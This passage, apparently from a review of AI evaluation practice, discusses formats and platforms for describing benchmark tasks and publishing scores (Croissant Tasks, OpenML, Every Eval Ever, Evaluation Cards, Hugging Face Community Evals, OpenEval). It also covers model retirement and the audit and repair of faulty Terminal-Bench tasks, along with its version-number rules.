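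One result supports the case for independent implementations. NOVA's paper reports 5.30 for a score called binary F1, while both agents scored above 87 with code that the experts judged correct. A newer model is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and Benjelloun and colleagues mention a possible error in the original script. Rerunning the script would not have revealed such an error, though finding it still requires the original code.

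The experiments also depended on the original code more than is apparent from the headline figures. For MedSG-Bench, both routes were complete only after the team supplied settings from the original evaluation script. For SAGE-Eval, both agents first wrote a judge prompt without worked examples, then needed another prompt from a human. A better coding agent might avoid the simplified metrics, but it could not recover a prompt or setting that is in neither the paper nor the task file.

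An independent implementation is therefore useful for testing a claim such as "models often miss deleted text", but it is poorly suited to adding leaderboard entries, because a prompt difference like the one in AbsenceBench could outweigh the difference between two models. Organisers who want to support both uses should publish the task file with the exact prompts and scoring code, and require ranked entries to use the shared code.

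### OpenML's tasks and benchmark suites

OpenML, an open-source platform for sharing machine-learning experiments, has used structured task descriptions for more than ten years. A "task" on OpenML specifies the dataset, the column to predict, the type of problem and the exact split into training and test data. A "flow" describes an algorithm with its settings and software dependencies, and a "run" records the results of applying a flow to a task. One dataset can have many tasks, so results for predicting different columns of the same table are kept separate.

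*OpenML* (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the researcher's software downloads the data and the split, trains a model locally, and uploads the predictions with a description of the flow. OpenML's server then computes the scores. All entries on a task therefore share one split and one scoring program, so "accuracy" means the same thing for every team. Croissant Tasks cannot ensure this just by naming the metric.

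The uploaded runs are also useful as data. Bischl and colleagues downloaded hundreds of earlier results for one algorithm on a letter-recognition task and plotted how two of its settings affected accuracy, without running any new experiments.

Researchers can also group tasks into a benchmark suite. The best known, OpenML-CC18, contains 72 classification tasks that meet criteria such as a limit on dataset size. Researchers who report results on the whole suite identify all 72 datasets and their splits with one name, and they cannot quietly leave out the tasks on which their method did badly.

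Bischl and colleagues count more than 1,500 publications that have used OpenML. They started from papers that cite the platform, so the count may include many that only took a dataset. Even so, no newer format for describing tasks has nearly as much documented use.

OpenML works best for tables of data, which make up the vast majority of its datasets. Its task types, such as classification, regression and survival analysis, do not obviously suit a chatbot's free-text answers. The platform can automatically rebuild models from common libraries such as scikit-learn, but custom programs are still difficult to rebuild, and Bischl and colleagues acknowledge that OpenML cannot guarantee full reproducibility. Researchers also download the test data to their own computers, so an OpenML task cannot serve as a hidden test.

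Benjelloun and colleagues raise a different objection, that such platforms tie the definition of a task to their own software. A Croissant Tasks file could in principle move from Codabench to another platform, just as a Croissant file already describes the same dataset on several hosts. The two approaches do not compete, and Joaquin Vanschoren co-wrote both papers.

### An ontology for satellite-image experiments

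A third approach uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. The satellite-image benchmark cited above compares ten models on ten datasets and describes them in four linked layers. The dataset layer includes the spectral bands and classes, and the method layer describes the type of model. The experiment layer records each run's parameters and use of computing resources, and the evaluation layer holds the results. A program can follow the links from a score back to the run, model and dataset that produced it.

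Each result in the evaluation layer includes the measure, its value, the part of the data (training, validation or test) and the method of averaging. The method is needed because "accuracy" alone doesn't specify how the scores were averaged. In the two-subject example, the label "macro" would identify the 70% as an average of subject scores, and "micro" would identify the 54% as an average over all questions.

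The records use established vocabularies where these exist, including DCAT, a web standard for data catalogues, and the European MLDCAT-AP. They also use the AI4QC ontology, which comes from Bias Variance Labs, the company where the benchmark's first author works. A program that reads the records must therefore handle several vocabularies, some of which are rarely used elsewhere. The schema describes completed experiments and has nothing like the placeholders in Croissant Tasks, so a newcomer cannot learn from it what a new entry must contain.

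The team has put the annotated files on GitHub, but the searchable web catalogue that would use them is unfinished. For now, the ontology shows how precisely a team can record its benchmark's results. Its value for comparing results across benchmarks depends on whether other teams adopt the same terms.

### Adoption at the end of 2026

Croissant Tasks is still a proposal. The Croissant project's GitHub repository holds the specification, the MMLU example and the files from the five-paper study. Users who follow the published instructions fetch the latest version of the rules, so two people who convert the same paper a month apart may check their files against different rules. Benjelloun and colleagues say the format still needs, among other things, editors, visualisers and support from benchmark platforms.

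They also expect that wide adoption will require a mandate from leading conferences. The 2026 call for papers for the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track requires code for executable benchmarks but does not mention task files. Vanschoren is one of the track's five chairs, but the metadata rules that Vanschoren and colleagues issued cover only datasets. Submissions closed on 6 May, the same month the format appeared, so it was too early to require the format for 2026. The 2027 call will be a better test of whether NeurIPS will mandate it.

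Benchmark authors have meanwhile adopted the Croissant dataset format. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a robotics benchmark released in October, includes Croissant metadata on sensitive information and synthetic data, but organises its 312 tasks with its own configuration. Croissant's development process has also inspired *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a schema for publishing scores.

Some tests of AI agents already use a different format, Harbor, which stores each task as a folder containing instructions in ordinary language and a settings file. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) uses it for 82 tasks based on its contributors' own research experience. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) uses only existing public tasks and leaves their environments, instructions and checking programs unchanged. It identifies each task by its name in Harbor's registry and by a commit, the code that marks one exact state of a repository.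 One source collection has no stated licence, so the team refers to the tasks without redistributing them.

Because Harbor keeps the checking program with the instructions, two teams that use the same commit apply the same test. However, they then depend on that program and its environment, a dependence that Benjelloun and colleagues wanted to avoid. An organiser can combine the two approaches, since the `implementation` property in a Croissant Tasks file can link to source code or a container.

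## Publishing results that can be found and compared

Scores from even a well-described evaluation are hard to compare once they are shared, because papers, leaderboards, blog posts and the logs of different harnesses each have their own format. Two scores under the same benchmark name may not measure the same thing. Meta's language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on MMLU in HELM, a widely used harness, and 48.8 in another, lm-eval. *Every Eval Ever* attributes the gap to the harnesses. Among other differences, lm-eval takes the multiple-choice option with the highest probability as the model's answer, whereas HELM compares the text the model writes with the correct answer.

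Results reported under the same metric name may also be computed with different formulas. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better, and researchers use it to measure how much compressing a model harms its predictions. The formula is exp(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error over the text and N is the text's length. Some scripts count the length in tokens and others count words. For Llama-2-7B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, counting tokens gives 5.47 and counting words gives 8.79. Someone who compresses the model, measures 6.0 per token and compares it with a published 8.79 would wrongly conclude that compression had improved the model.

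### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

Every Eval Ever is a common format for evaluation results and a public collection of records in that format. Each record is a text file about one run of one model. Here is a simplified record for the small model in the earlier MMLU example, in which only the score is real:

```
evaluation_id               mmlu/openai/small-gpt/1780300000
source_metadata
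  source_type               evaluation_run
  evaluator_relationship    self
eval_library                Inspect AI, version 0.3
model_info
  id                        openai/small-gpt
  inference_platform        openai
evaluation_results
  evaluation_name           mmlu
  source_data               the MMLU questions on Hugging Face
  metric_config             accuracy, 0 to 100, lower_is_better: false
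  score_details             25.9
  generation_config         temperature 0; max_tokens 10; 5 worked examples
detailed_evaluation_results link to the item-level file, with checksum
```

The source block separates results produced by running the test from results that a contributor copied from a paper or leaderboard. It also records whether the tester was the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor. These categories overlap, because a developer can contribute its own results. A reader therefore can't tell from the value `self` whether the tester had a stake in the score.

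The model block gives the model's name and how the tester accessed it. For a model behind an API, it lists the company that served the model. For a model on the tester's own machine, it lists the inference engine and its version. This choice changed one model's score by more than 16 points in tests by Pape and colleagues.

The settings include the temperature and the limit on output length. If a contributor does not know a setting, its field stays empty, because a program that filled in a default temperature of 0 would record a value that nobody had checked.

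The metric block records the score's type and range and whether lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but poor on a test that measures the share of programs that work.

The last line of the record links to an optional file of item-level results, with a row for each question. One row might contain:

```
sample_id            anatomy-17
interaction_type     single_turn
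input                the question and its options; correct answer B
output               "The answer is B"
answer_attribution   extracted "B" from the output
evaluation           score 1; is_correct: true
```

This row shows that the harness accepted a full sentence and extracted the letter from it. If each row also names its subject, a reader can compute both averages from the earlier two-subject example, 54% and 70%, whichever one the author reported. For conversations and AI agents, the row holds the whole exchange, including the agent's use of tools.

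Contributors can produce records automatically from the logs of HELM, lm-eval and Inspect AI, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute. A validator then checks each record for missing fields and wrong data types, but it cannot check whether the score is correct. The maintainers do not choose between valid runs, so they keep both LLaMA scores and list the harness in each record.

Nobody may edit a record once the maintainers have accepted it, since an edit would undermine any analysis that had used the record. Under the project's proposed rules, a correction is a new record that supersedes the old one. The maintainers would mark a faulty record as retracted but not delete it.

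### What the pooled results revealed

By 4 May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results from 31 source formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The model total is too high because some models are counted more than once. The list of the 25 most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 results each, and also counts Gemini 2.5 Pro twice. Although the records share a format, they do not yet use consistent model names. Principle F1 addresses this kind of problem with unique identifiers.

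More than 98% of the results do not identify the platform that served the model. This figure depends heavily on alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research papers, which supplied 71% of the results. If each of the 31 formats counts equally, an average of 27% of results identify the platform and 23% give the temperature. Some omissions are legitimate, since testers who run a model locally name an engine instead of a platform. Still, a reader will usually not find the temperature behind a published score.

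The item-level format let the team check old results in detail. They reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and matched each question with its official counterpart by a checksum of the prompt and correct answer. The questions matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons.

The other three all involved Entity-Matching, in which a model compares product listings from two shops. The official and new runs used the same data, random seed and question numbers, yet none of the 1,000 questions was the same. A newer version of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, had put the rows in a different order before the program drew its sample. Anyone matching the results by question number would have compared answers to different questions.

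On a synthetic reasoning test, the official record for the model Pythia-6.9B contained empty answers and zero scores, while the new run produced text that earned some points. The team could see the discrepancy in the records but needed HELM's own files to explain it. The model had begun each answer with a line break, which HELM treated as the end of the answer.

On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores agreed. Perfect agreement was unlikely, because the test's settings make the model choose its words partly at random. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is about 92% when p is 4%.

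Pooled results also show how much an agent's score depends on its scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the better scaffold changed with the model:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2%, $332 | 77.8%, $87 |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1%, $412 | 42.2%, $169 |

A leaderboard that named only the model could list Opus 4.5 at either 42% or 78%.

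The team's rough estimate is that rerunning every evaluation in the collection would cost about $221,000 at the prices of a mid-range model, assuming 1,000 short questions per benchmark. With a very cheap model and no AI judge, the cost falls to about $4,000. The estimate excludes agent tests, which would raise it considerably.

### Evaluation Cards

Every Eval Ever leaves the interpretation of its records to the reader. *Evaluation Cards* presents a website that combines these records with descriptions of benchmarks and models and flags weaknesses in the reporting. The site first maps variant names such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to stable identifiers. This removes much of the duplication, but it risks merging results from different releases, because "gpt-4" has referred to more than one.

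The site then places each score in a hierarchy of up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a split and a metric. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the "advanced-math" split of MATH-500 in the index published by Artificial Analysis. Someone comparing it with another model's score on the full MATH benchmark would be comparing results on different sets of questions.

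Each score also receives four signals:

| Signal | What a reader learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the basic settings for a rerun are available | Covers only temperature and output limit, plus three fields for agents |
| Completeness | How much of the benchmark's documentation exists | Counts filled fields, whatever their quality |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score | Relies on the reporter's own statement |
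| Comparability | Whether scores differ by more than 5% between reporters or set-ups | Ignores chance variation |

The reproducibility signal is lenient. A result can pass even if nobody published the prompt, although the prompt made a large difference when the coding agents rebuilt AbsenceBench. Even so, nearly all results failed. On the 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both developers and independent testers, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while independent testers supplied an average of 16.6%.

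Readers can rarely check a score against a second source, because 98.2% of the pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since two more correct answers on a 30-question test are enough to exceed the threshold.

The site shows the same data in two views. The research view lists the missing settings by name. The summary view, meant for regulators and other non-specialists, replaces the list with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

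### Scores on the model's own page

People choosing a model may never visit a separate site for evaluation results. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) announced a feature that puts scores on pages they already visit. A benchmark's owner adds a file to its dataset on Hugging Face that specifies, in Inspect AI's format, how to run the test. Testers put their scores in small files in the model's repository. Hugging Face then displays each score on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard.

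According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a score file needs only the dataset, the task and the score. The date, the source and a free-text note are optional, and there is no dedicated field for temperature or the prompt. The benchmark's file may fix some of these settings, but the score alone does not prove that the tester followed them. For a "verified" badge, the test must run on Hugging Face's computing service.

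Anyone can propose a score for any model by opening a pull request, a public request to change a repository, and the score appears as a community result while the request is open. The model's authors can close such requests and hide results, so a model page can show only the scores that suit them. The repository's history preserves the changes, but few visitors will read it.

The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Every Eval Ever, has connected it to Hugging Face. The coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to use a converter that writes the short Hugging Face file from a full record and links back to that record. A reader who doubts a score can follow the link to find the settings and, if the tester supplied them, the individual answers. Before submitting a new score, the converter also searches the model's repository and open requests for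 existing scores and flags any conflict. It supports four benchmarks so far and excludes models without a Hugging Face repository, including many commercial models.

### The case for releasing every answer

None of these systems requires item-level results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish them alongside the average score by default. To show that this is feasible, its research team built OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items.

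The team used methods from educational testing to look for bad questions. For each question, they calculated the share of models that answered correctly and the correlation between success on that question and the score on the rest of the test. The correlation is high when strong models get a question right and weak ones get it wrong. A correlation near or below zero may mean that the question is ambiguous or its official answer is wrong.

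Among 567 MMLU questions, one had a correlation of 0.84, while on two others some of the stronger models did worse than weaker ones. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options, had a smaller proportion of weak questions, as its designers intended, but many of its questions were already too easy for models released after June 2024. The comparison is not exact because the team tested different models on the two benchmarks.

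Their clearest result concerns bAbI Task 15, a test of simple deduction. In one question, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model has to say what Emily is afraid of. The team grouped the questions by the pattern of which models answered them correctly. The groups largely followed the answer:

| Correct answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 225 | 0 | 0 |
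| Cat | 221 | 3 | 0 |
| Wolf | 6 | 326 | 0 |
| Sheep | 0 | 0 | 240 |

If the test measured only deduction, the animal in the answer should not matter this much. Models apparently differ in which animals they tend to name. A model that tends to name "wolf", perhaps because people commonly fear wolves, would gain points without reasoning any better, and this would not be visible in the average score.

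One objection is that publishing test items makes contamination worse. The OpenEval team replies that a standard release helps developers find the items and filter them out of their training data. Like canary strings, this depends on developers cooperating. If an item-level file does leak into training data, it is especially damaging because it pairs each question with its correct answer.

The team's other suggestion, to delay publication for a fixed period, is more convincing. In the meantime, organisers can publish each model's score on each numbered question without the question text. Outsiders could then find questions that are too easy or that fail to separate strong models from weak ones. This would not have revealed the bAbI problem, because outsiders would have needed the answers to find it.

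Cost is a weaker objection. Testers have already paid for the models' responses, so they only need to convert, check and upload them. But a shared collection also needs funding for storage and maintenance every year, which is harder to secure than funding for a single upload.

The OpenEval paper addresses privacy only with the condition that release be "legally and ethically feasible", but the problem needs more attention. The sample record on OpenEval's website reproduces a conversation from WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. That conversation is a harmless set of exercises, but other users may mention their names or illnesses, and a medical model's answer can repeat details from a patient's file. A hospital could publish only a score for each case, but Every Eval Ever's item-level format requires an input field for the prompt and the correct answer, which the hospital would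 have to fill with a placeholder.

### What became of Papers with Code

Papers with Code, which launched in 2018, was for years the main index linking machine-learning papers to their code and benchmark scores. According to *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), a page on the competing site CodeSOTA, Meta shut the index down in July 2025, and its address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face.

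*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that the losses from the Papers with Code shutdown include historical benchmark tables, task leaderboards and links to independent implementations, and that some cannot be recovered. Challenge data also disappeared. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, Arnaud describes uploading datasets related to Bacteria Biotope, a 2019 language-processing challenge, and later being unable to find them on Hugging Face. Arnaud had received no notice of the shutdown.

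Some of the material survives in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which holds old evaluation tables and about 300,000 links between papers and code. Papers with Code had offered its full data for download, but the links it published all pointed to its own domain, so after the shutdown anyone without a saved copy had to rely on someone else's.

In May 2026 an engineer at Hugging Face relaunched the PapersWithCode site under its old name. A week later it had about 3,000 results (Niels, 2026, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*). AI can now extract new results from papers, which makes them easier to collect but does not make them comparable. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which covers models for networks of linked data, acknowledges that its automatic process may combine results from different test procedures in one ranking.

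Pooled results from papers that report scores on the Cornell dataset show that, in 57.3% of these papers, the best known score for a multilayer perceptron beats every more elaborate method in the paper. A multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network that ignores the links in the data. Some of the best scores may come from an easier test procedure, so the percentage is uncertain. Even so, authors who had looked up the earlier scores would have had a stronger baseline to beat.

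Much of this work again depends on one company. Hugging Face hosts the Every Eval Ever collection, the Community Evals scores, the Papers with Code archive and the backups of the relaunched site, nielsr's *paperswithcode-backups*. Papers with Code accepted results from any platform, but Hugging Face requires the model to be on its own site. Hugging Face has already ended one prominent ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which its *Leaderboards and Evaluations* describes in the past tense.

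As suggested earlier for test data, organisers can keep results on Hugging Face for visibility and deposit a reference copy, including any item-level file they can release, in a repository that gives it a DOI. The paper and the leaderboard can then cite that DOI. Each Every Eval Ever record has a unique number, but model pages link to an address on Hugging Face, so the number alone would not lead a reader to a copy elsewhere. The deposit also needs an open licence so that outsiders can legally make further copies before another site closes.

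## Keeping a benchmark working after release

An archived copy preserves a benchmark's old results, but researchers also need to run new models on the benchmark and sometimes rerun old ones. This can become impossible even if nobody edits the benchmark's files. A task may install a package that later changes, or read a web page that disappears. The platform that hosts the test may close, and a company may withdraw a model whose score is on the leaderboard. The fullest account of such damage, and of one way to repair it, concerns Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents that work through the command line. Its maintainers revised 28 of its 89 tasks about six months after releasing them.

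### Models and platforms that disappear

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt. All the measurements went through one commercial service and ended on 11 June 2026. On 15 July the provider withdrew four of the eight models, including the top two. By 17 August, 10 of the 15 models named in the study were gone.

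Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could continue the analysis without the models, for example by checking how many of the rules marked in each prompt a model had copied correctly. An earlier version of the study reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected that the cause was a 60-second limit in the study's own program, which recorded slow answers as failed connections. Sarkar could not test this because the models were no longer available, and withdrew the claim.

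These were open models, so someone could still run them on other computers, though with a different engine and perhaps different settings. Users of closed commercial models don't have this option. Sarkar cites the case of Johnson and Obradovich, who could no longer submit the prompts from their own published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003.

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) extracted the names of language models from the abstracts of biomedical papers and looked up retirement dates for the 50 most frequent. Of 8,931 mentions, 41.6% involved a model that its provider had retired before the paper appeared or would retire within two years afterwards. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for 16 months, and a third of the papers that mention it appeared after its retirement. GPT-5, released in August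 2025, is due to retire on 11 December 2026. The researchers counted models without an announced retirement date as safe, so the 41.6% figure will probably rise.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports that a GPT model's error in predicting the properties of materials shifted by nearly half a unit within a day, after OpenAI changed the service behind the model name on 20 November 2024.

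Benchmark organisers cannot keep a commercial model running, but they can require each entry to report the model's dated version name, the run date and every output. They can also store an open-weight model and run it on the same machine at every benchmark release. If its score changes by more than chance would explain, the benchmark has changed, since the model is the same. Evaluations that use a commercial model as a judge also depend on that model staying available, because nobody can apply the old marking standard once it is withdrawn.

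Hosting platforms usually give more warning. In April 2025, *Progressive migration from CodaLab to CodaBench* (Letournel, 2025) announced that CodaLab would accept no new competitions after September. Organisers still started 100 public competitions on CodaLab in its final year, according to Codabench. They could move their bundles to Codabench, but a bundle does not necessarily include what participants submitted. The organisers of the BEA 2019 Shared Task, a competition on correcting grammatical errors, had to change servers when CodaLab phased out its old ones, and they could not transfer past submissions. The detailed results survived, so readers can still see the earlier scores. But if the organisers find an error in the reference answers, they can rescore those entries only if the participants kept copies.

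### What was wrong with 28 of 89 tasks

A Terminal-Bench task consists of written instructions, a container in which the agent works, a reference solution known to be correct, tests that grade the result after the agent stops, and limits on time, memory and processors. Version 2.0, released in November 2025, went through human review, AI-assisted review and attempts to cheat the tests, but within months it had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks.

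The Terminal-Bench maintainers fixed 28 tasks in version 2.1, released on 6 May (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight of the tasks had two faults each. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair in detail.

| Fault | Tasks | Example | Rule for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagree | 16 (57%) | Tests rejected any change to a database file, which the instructions did not forbid | Accept every solution that satisfies the task as written |
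| Task drift | 12 (43%) | A container that no longer built properly left the tests without the right answer | Remove the outside dependency, or fix its version |
| Environment fault | 8 (29%) | Too little memory for the reference solution to run reliably | Allow at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests need |

Task drift is a change in a task after release, caused by a change in something the task depends on. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed, ready-made containers to prevent this. But many tasks need the internet, and a fixed container still downloads whatever a website or package server offers at the time.

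The published accounts differ on two points. The release announcement reports nine drifted tasks, while the paper reports 12. The announcement also gives a different reason for repairing the database task, query-optimize, which is that the tests expected one dialect of SQL, the database query language, and the instructions asked for another. Both explanations may be true, since a task can have several faults. Anyone who wants to know why scores on that task changed would still have to read the maintainers' discussion on GitHub.

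Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had already published its own corrected version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to describe what the tests check. The maintainers of 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. The maintainers' method is better for measuring skill, because instructions that describe what the tests check give away part of the solution. Z.ai also adapted the containers to one scaffold. On five tasks it told the agent not to open images directly, which would handicap a model that can read them. The 2.1 repairs contain nothing specific to a scaffold.

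### How the audit works

Buchanan and colleagues divide the audit among three AI agents and a human. The first agent collects the task's files, records of earlier attempts and users' complaints, without judging them. The second assigns the task to one of the three fault categories or to "no defect found", locates the fault and proposes a repair. The third challenges this report by running the reference solution, looking for missing evidence, and checking whether the proposed repair removes the fault or only its symptom. For example, loosening a pattern in a test until it accepts one wrongly rejected answer may still leave other correct answers rejected.

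The agents can only propose changes. A maintainer reads each one and decides whether to accept it.

The workflow flagged 35 of the 89 tasks. The final list of repairs contained 28 tasks, including 20 that the workflow had flagged and eight that it had missed, which gives a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. Flagging tasks at random would give a precision of about 31%. A maintainer who relied on the workflow would read 35 reports instead of 89 but overlook more than a quarter of the faulty tasks. These figures may overstate the workflow's accuracy, because it had helped to produce the list of repairs against which Buchanan and colleagues scored it.

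A second test avoids some of this circularity. Buchanan and colleagues ran the workflow on 34 randomly chosen tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks, and the Harbor-Index team reviewed the same tasks by hand. The workflow flagged 14 tasks, and the team confirmed 12 of them. The workflow missed a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results, and a question with two plausible answers. These faults are hard to see without subject knowledge or repeated runs.

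### Why rerunning the reference solution detects drift

Different AI auditors often disagree about drift. Buchanan and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Two strong coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, reached 0.80 on the main fault category. Three cheaper models reached 0.55 to 0.77 on whether a task was faulty, about 0.6 on whether the fault was a mismatch or an environment problem, and only 0.21 to 0.41 on drift.

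Auditors probably miss drift because the evidence lies outside the task. The instructions, container recipe and tests they read are the same as on the day of release. Suppose the reference solution installs a package version that the server has since deleted. The command in the file still looks correct, but running the solution fails at once, whichever AI model is auditing the task. The maintainers can run this check automatically on every proposed change, and the workflow relies on it rather than on the auditors' labels to find drift.

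Buchanan and colleagues report that every drift fault they repaired broke the reference solution. Running the reference solution cannot detect drift that leaves it working. For example, if a website publishes a worked answer to a task, the task becomes much easier but the reference solution still passes. A single run can also miss an intermittent fault. Snorkel AI, a company that contributes to Terminal-Bench, reports that running reference solutions in parallel and back to back exposed failures that a single run did not. Maintainers should therefore run the check several times, and repeat it on a schedule because packages change even when nobody proposes a repair.

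### What the repair did to the scores

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold, on both versions. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), and no agent moved more than three places. With 19 agents, that correlation corresponds to a typical move of one or two places. The repair preserved the broad order but not the order of neighbouring agents, which is what people usually look up on a leaderboard.

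The size of the gain is easy to misread. The paper's abstract says that accuracy rose by over 10 percentage points, yet the line fitted to the 19 agents is

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0.

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would get 2.1 + 62.4 = 64.5% on the new one, a gain of only 4.5 points. The figure of over 10 points is the largest gain, not the typical one. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1 points, more than 7 points above the line, and climbed three places. An earlier workshop version, *Benchmarks as Software* by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, correctly gives the rise as "up to" 12 points.

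The pass rates on individual tasks support the smaller number:

| Measure | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Largest gain by one agent | 12.1 |
| Average gain on the 28 repaired tasks | 13.5 |
| The same gain spread over all 89 tasks | 4.2 |
| Fitted line, for an agent at 60% | 4.5 |

The repairs affected pass rates very differently from task to task, which the average does not show. Five tasks rose from pass rates of 15% or less to more than 50%, and in four of them the repair changed the tests. The rate on polyglot-c-py rose from 5% to 80%, so version 2.0 had apparently rejected many correct solutions. The rate fell on ten tasks. The largest fall, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on overfull-hbox, where drift had left the tests without the right answer and made them accept wrong ones. Drift can raise scores as well as lower them, and maintainers who investigate only failures will miss drift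 that raises scores.

The gain also depended on the agent's strength. The two weakest agents, both below 40% on version 2.0, scored slightly worse on 2.1. Nineteen of the repaired tasks were classed as hard, and making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that rarely solves hard tasks.

### Time limits are part of the test

More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Gemini CLI, Google's scaffold, to 68% with Claude Code. Buchanan and colleagues therefore gave some agents up to 32 times the normal time limit.

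With the normal time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic scaffold. The longer limit closed that gap and cut GPT-5.4 mini's gap from 30 points to 5, so most of Codex's apparent advantage was speed. Smaller models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved more tasks with extra time, but only up to a point.

Memory and processors also affect benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point difference in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the set-ups with the most and the least resources. This is larger than the average effect of repairing 28 tasks, and two laboratories could get such a difference while running the same version of the benchmark.

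A short time limit is legitimate if speed is part of what the organisers want to measure. Otherwise the limit should be long enough that it rarely decides the result. Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, gives every task eight hours, and the strongest models now almost never run out of time, according to its announcement. The longer limit makes runs more expensive. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard entry, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Organisers who relax the limit should therefore publish the cost next to the score.

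### Freeze, filter, repair, refresh or retire

Maintainers who learn of a fault have five options, and each gives up something different.

| Policy | What it keeps | What it costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the environment | Comparison with all old scores | Faults stay, and tasks cannot use the live internet | Terminal-Bench 2.0, in part |
| Filter out doubtful tasks | Trust in the remaining tasks | Fewer tasks, and perhaps an easier mix | WebArena Verified, for agents that use websites |
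| Repair them | The range of tasks | Old entries need new grades or new runs | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| Refresh with new tasks | Questions that models have not seen | Scores from different periods are hard to compare | LiveCodeBench, for programming |
| Retire the benchmark | Room for strong models to improve | The history of comparisons | MMLU, which gave way to MMLU-Pro |

Freezing takes the least work and suits a test that needs nothing from outside its container, but it would have kept the faulty tests of polyglot-c-py forever. Filtering works well when maintainers can't agree on a repair, but each removal narrows the test. Refreshing protects against contamination but doesn't fix older tasks that break. Repair keeps most of the benchmark's value if someone is paid or willing to do it indefinitely. It cannot undo contamination, which was one reason OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified.

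For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two because every recent model always solved them, two because models refused them, two because their solutions had become public, and two for other unresolved problems. The team also adds tasks in some releases and publishes the list of planned changes.

Removing tasks that a model solves lowers the model's score even though its ability hasn't changed. For example, a model that solves 25 of 74 tasks scores 33.8%. If the maintainers delete two tasks that it always solved, it solves 23 of 72 and scores 31.9%. A lower score on a new version of a benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

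### Version numbers and old entries

Terminal-Bench long used version numbers of the form x.y.z. Terminal-Bench's *Versioning* explained how to create a new number on GitHub but not what it meant for existing scores. With version 4.0, the team tied each position to an instruction for whoever keeps the leaderboard:

| Number that rises | What changed | What happens to old entries |
|---|---|---|
| First | Tasks, instructions, data, tools or resource limits | Run them again |
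| Second | The tests or the AI judge | Grade the saved outputs again |
| Third | Documentation, an unreliable reference solution, the fixed version of a package | Keep them |

Any change the agent could notice requires a new run. By this rule, Terminal-Bench 2.1 should have been 3.0, since it changed instructions and memory limits. Buchanan and colleagues list repairs to 28 tasks, 17 of which had changes the agent could notice. Another six had changes to the tests but none the agent could notice, and in the other five only the reference solution changed. If each task had its own version, a team could have updated an old entry by running 17 tasks instead of 89.

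The third category needs care. The task overfull-hbox is one of the five in which only the reference solution changed, yet its pass rate fell by more than 16 points because the repaired tests rejected answers that had passed before. Similarly, if a package changed before the maintainers fixed its version, earlier agents faced a different task. It is safer to keep an old entry only if the agent would have seen the same task and its saved output would receive the same grade.

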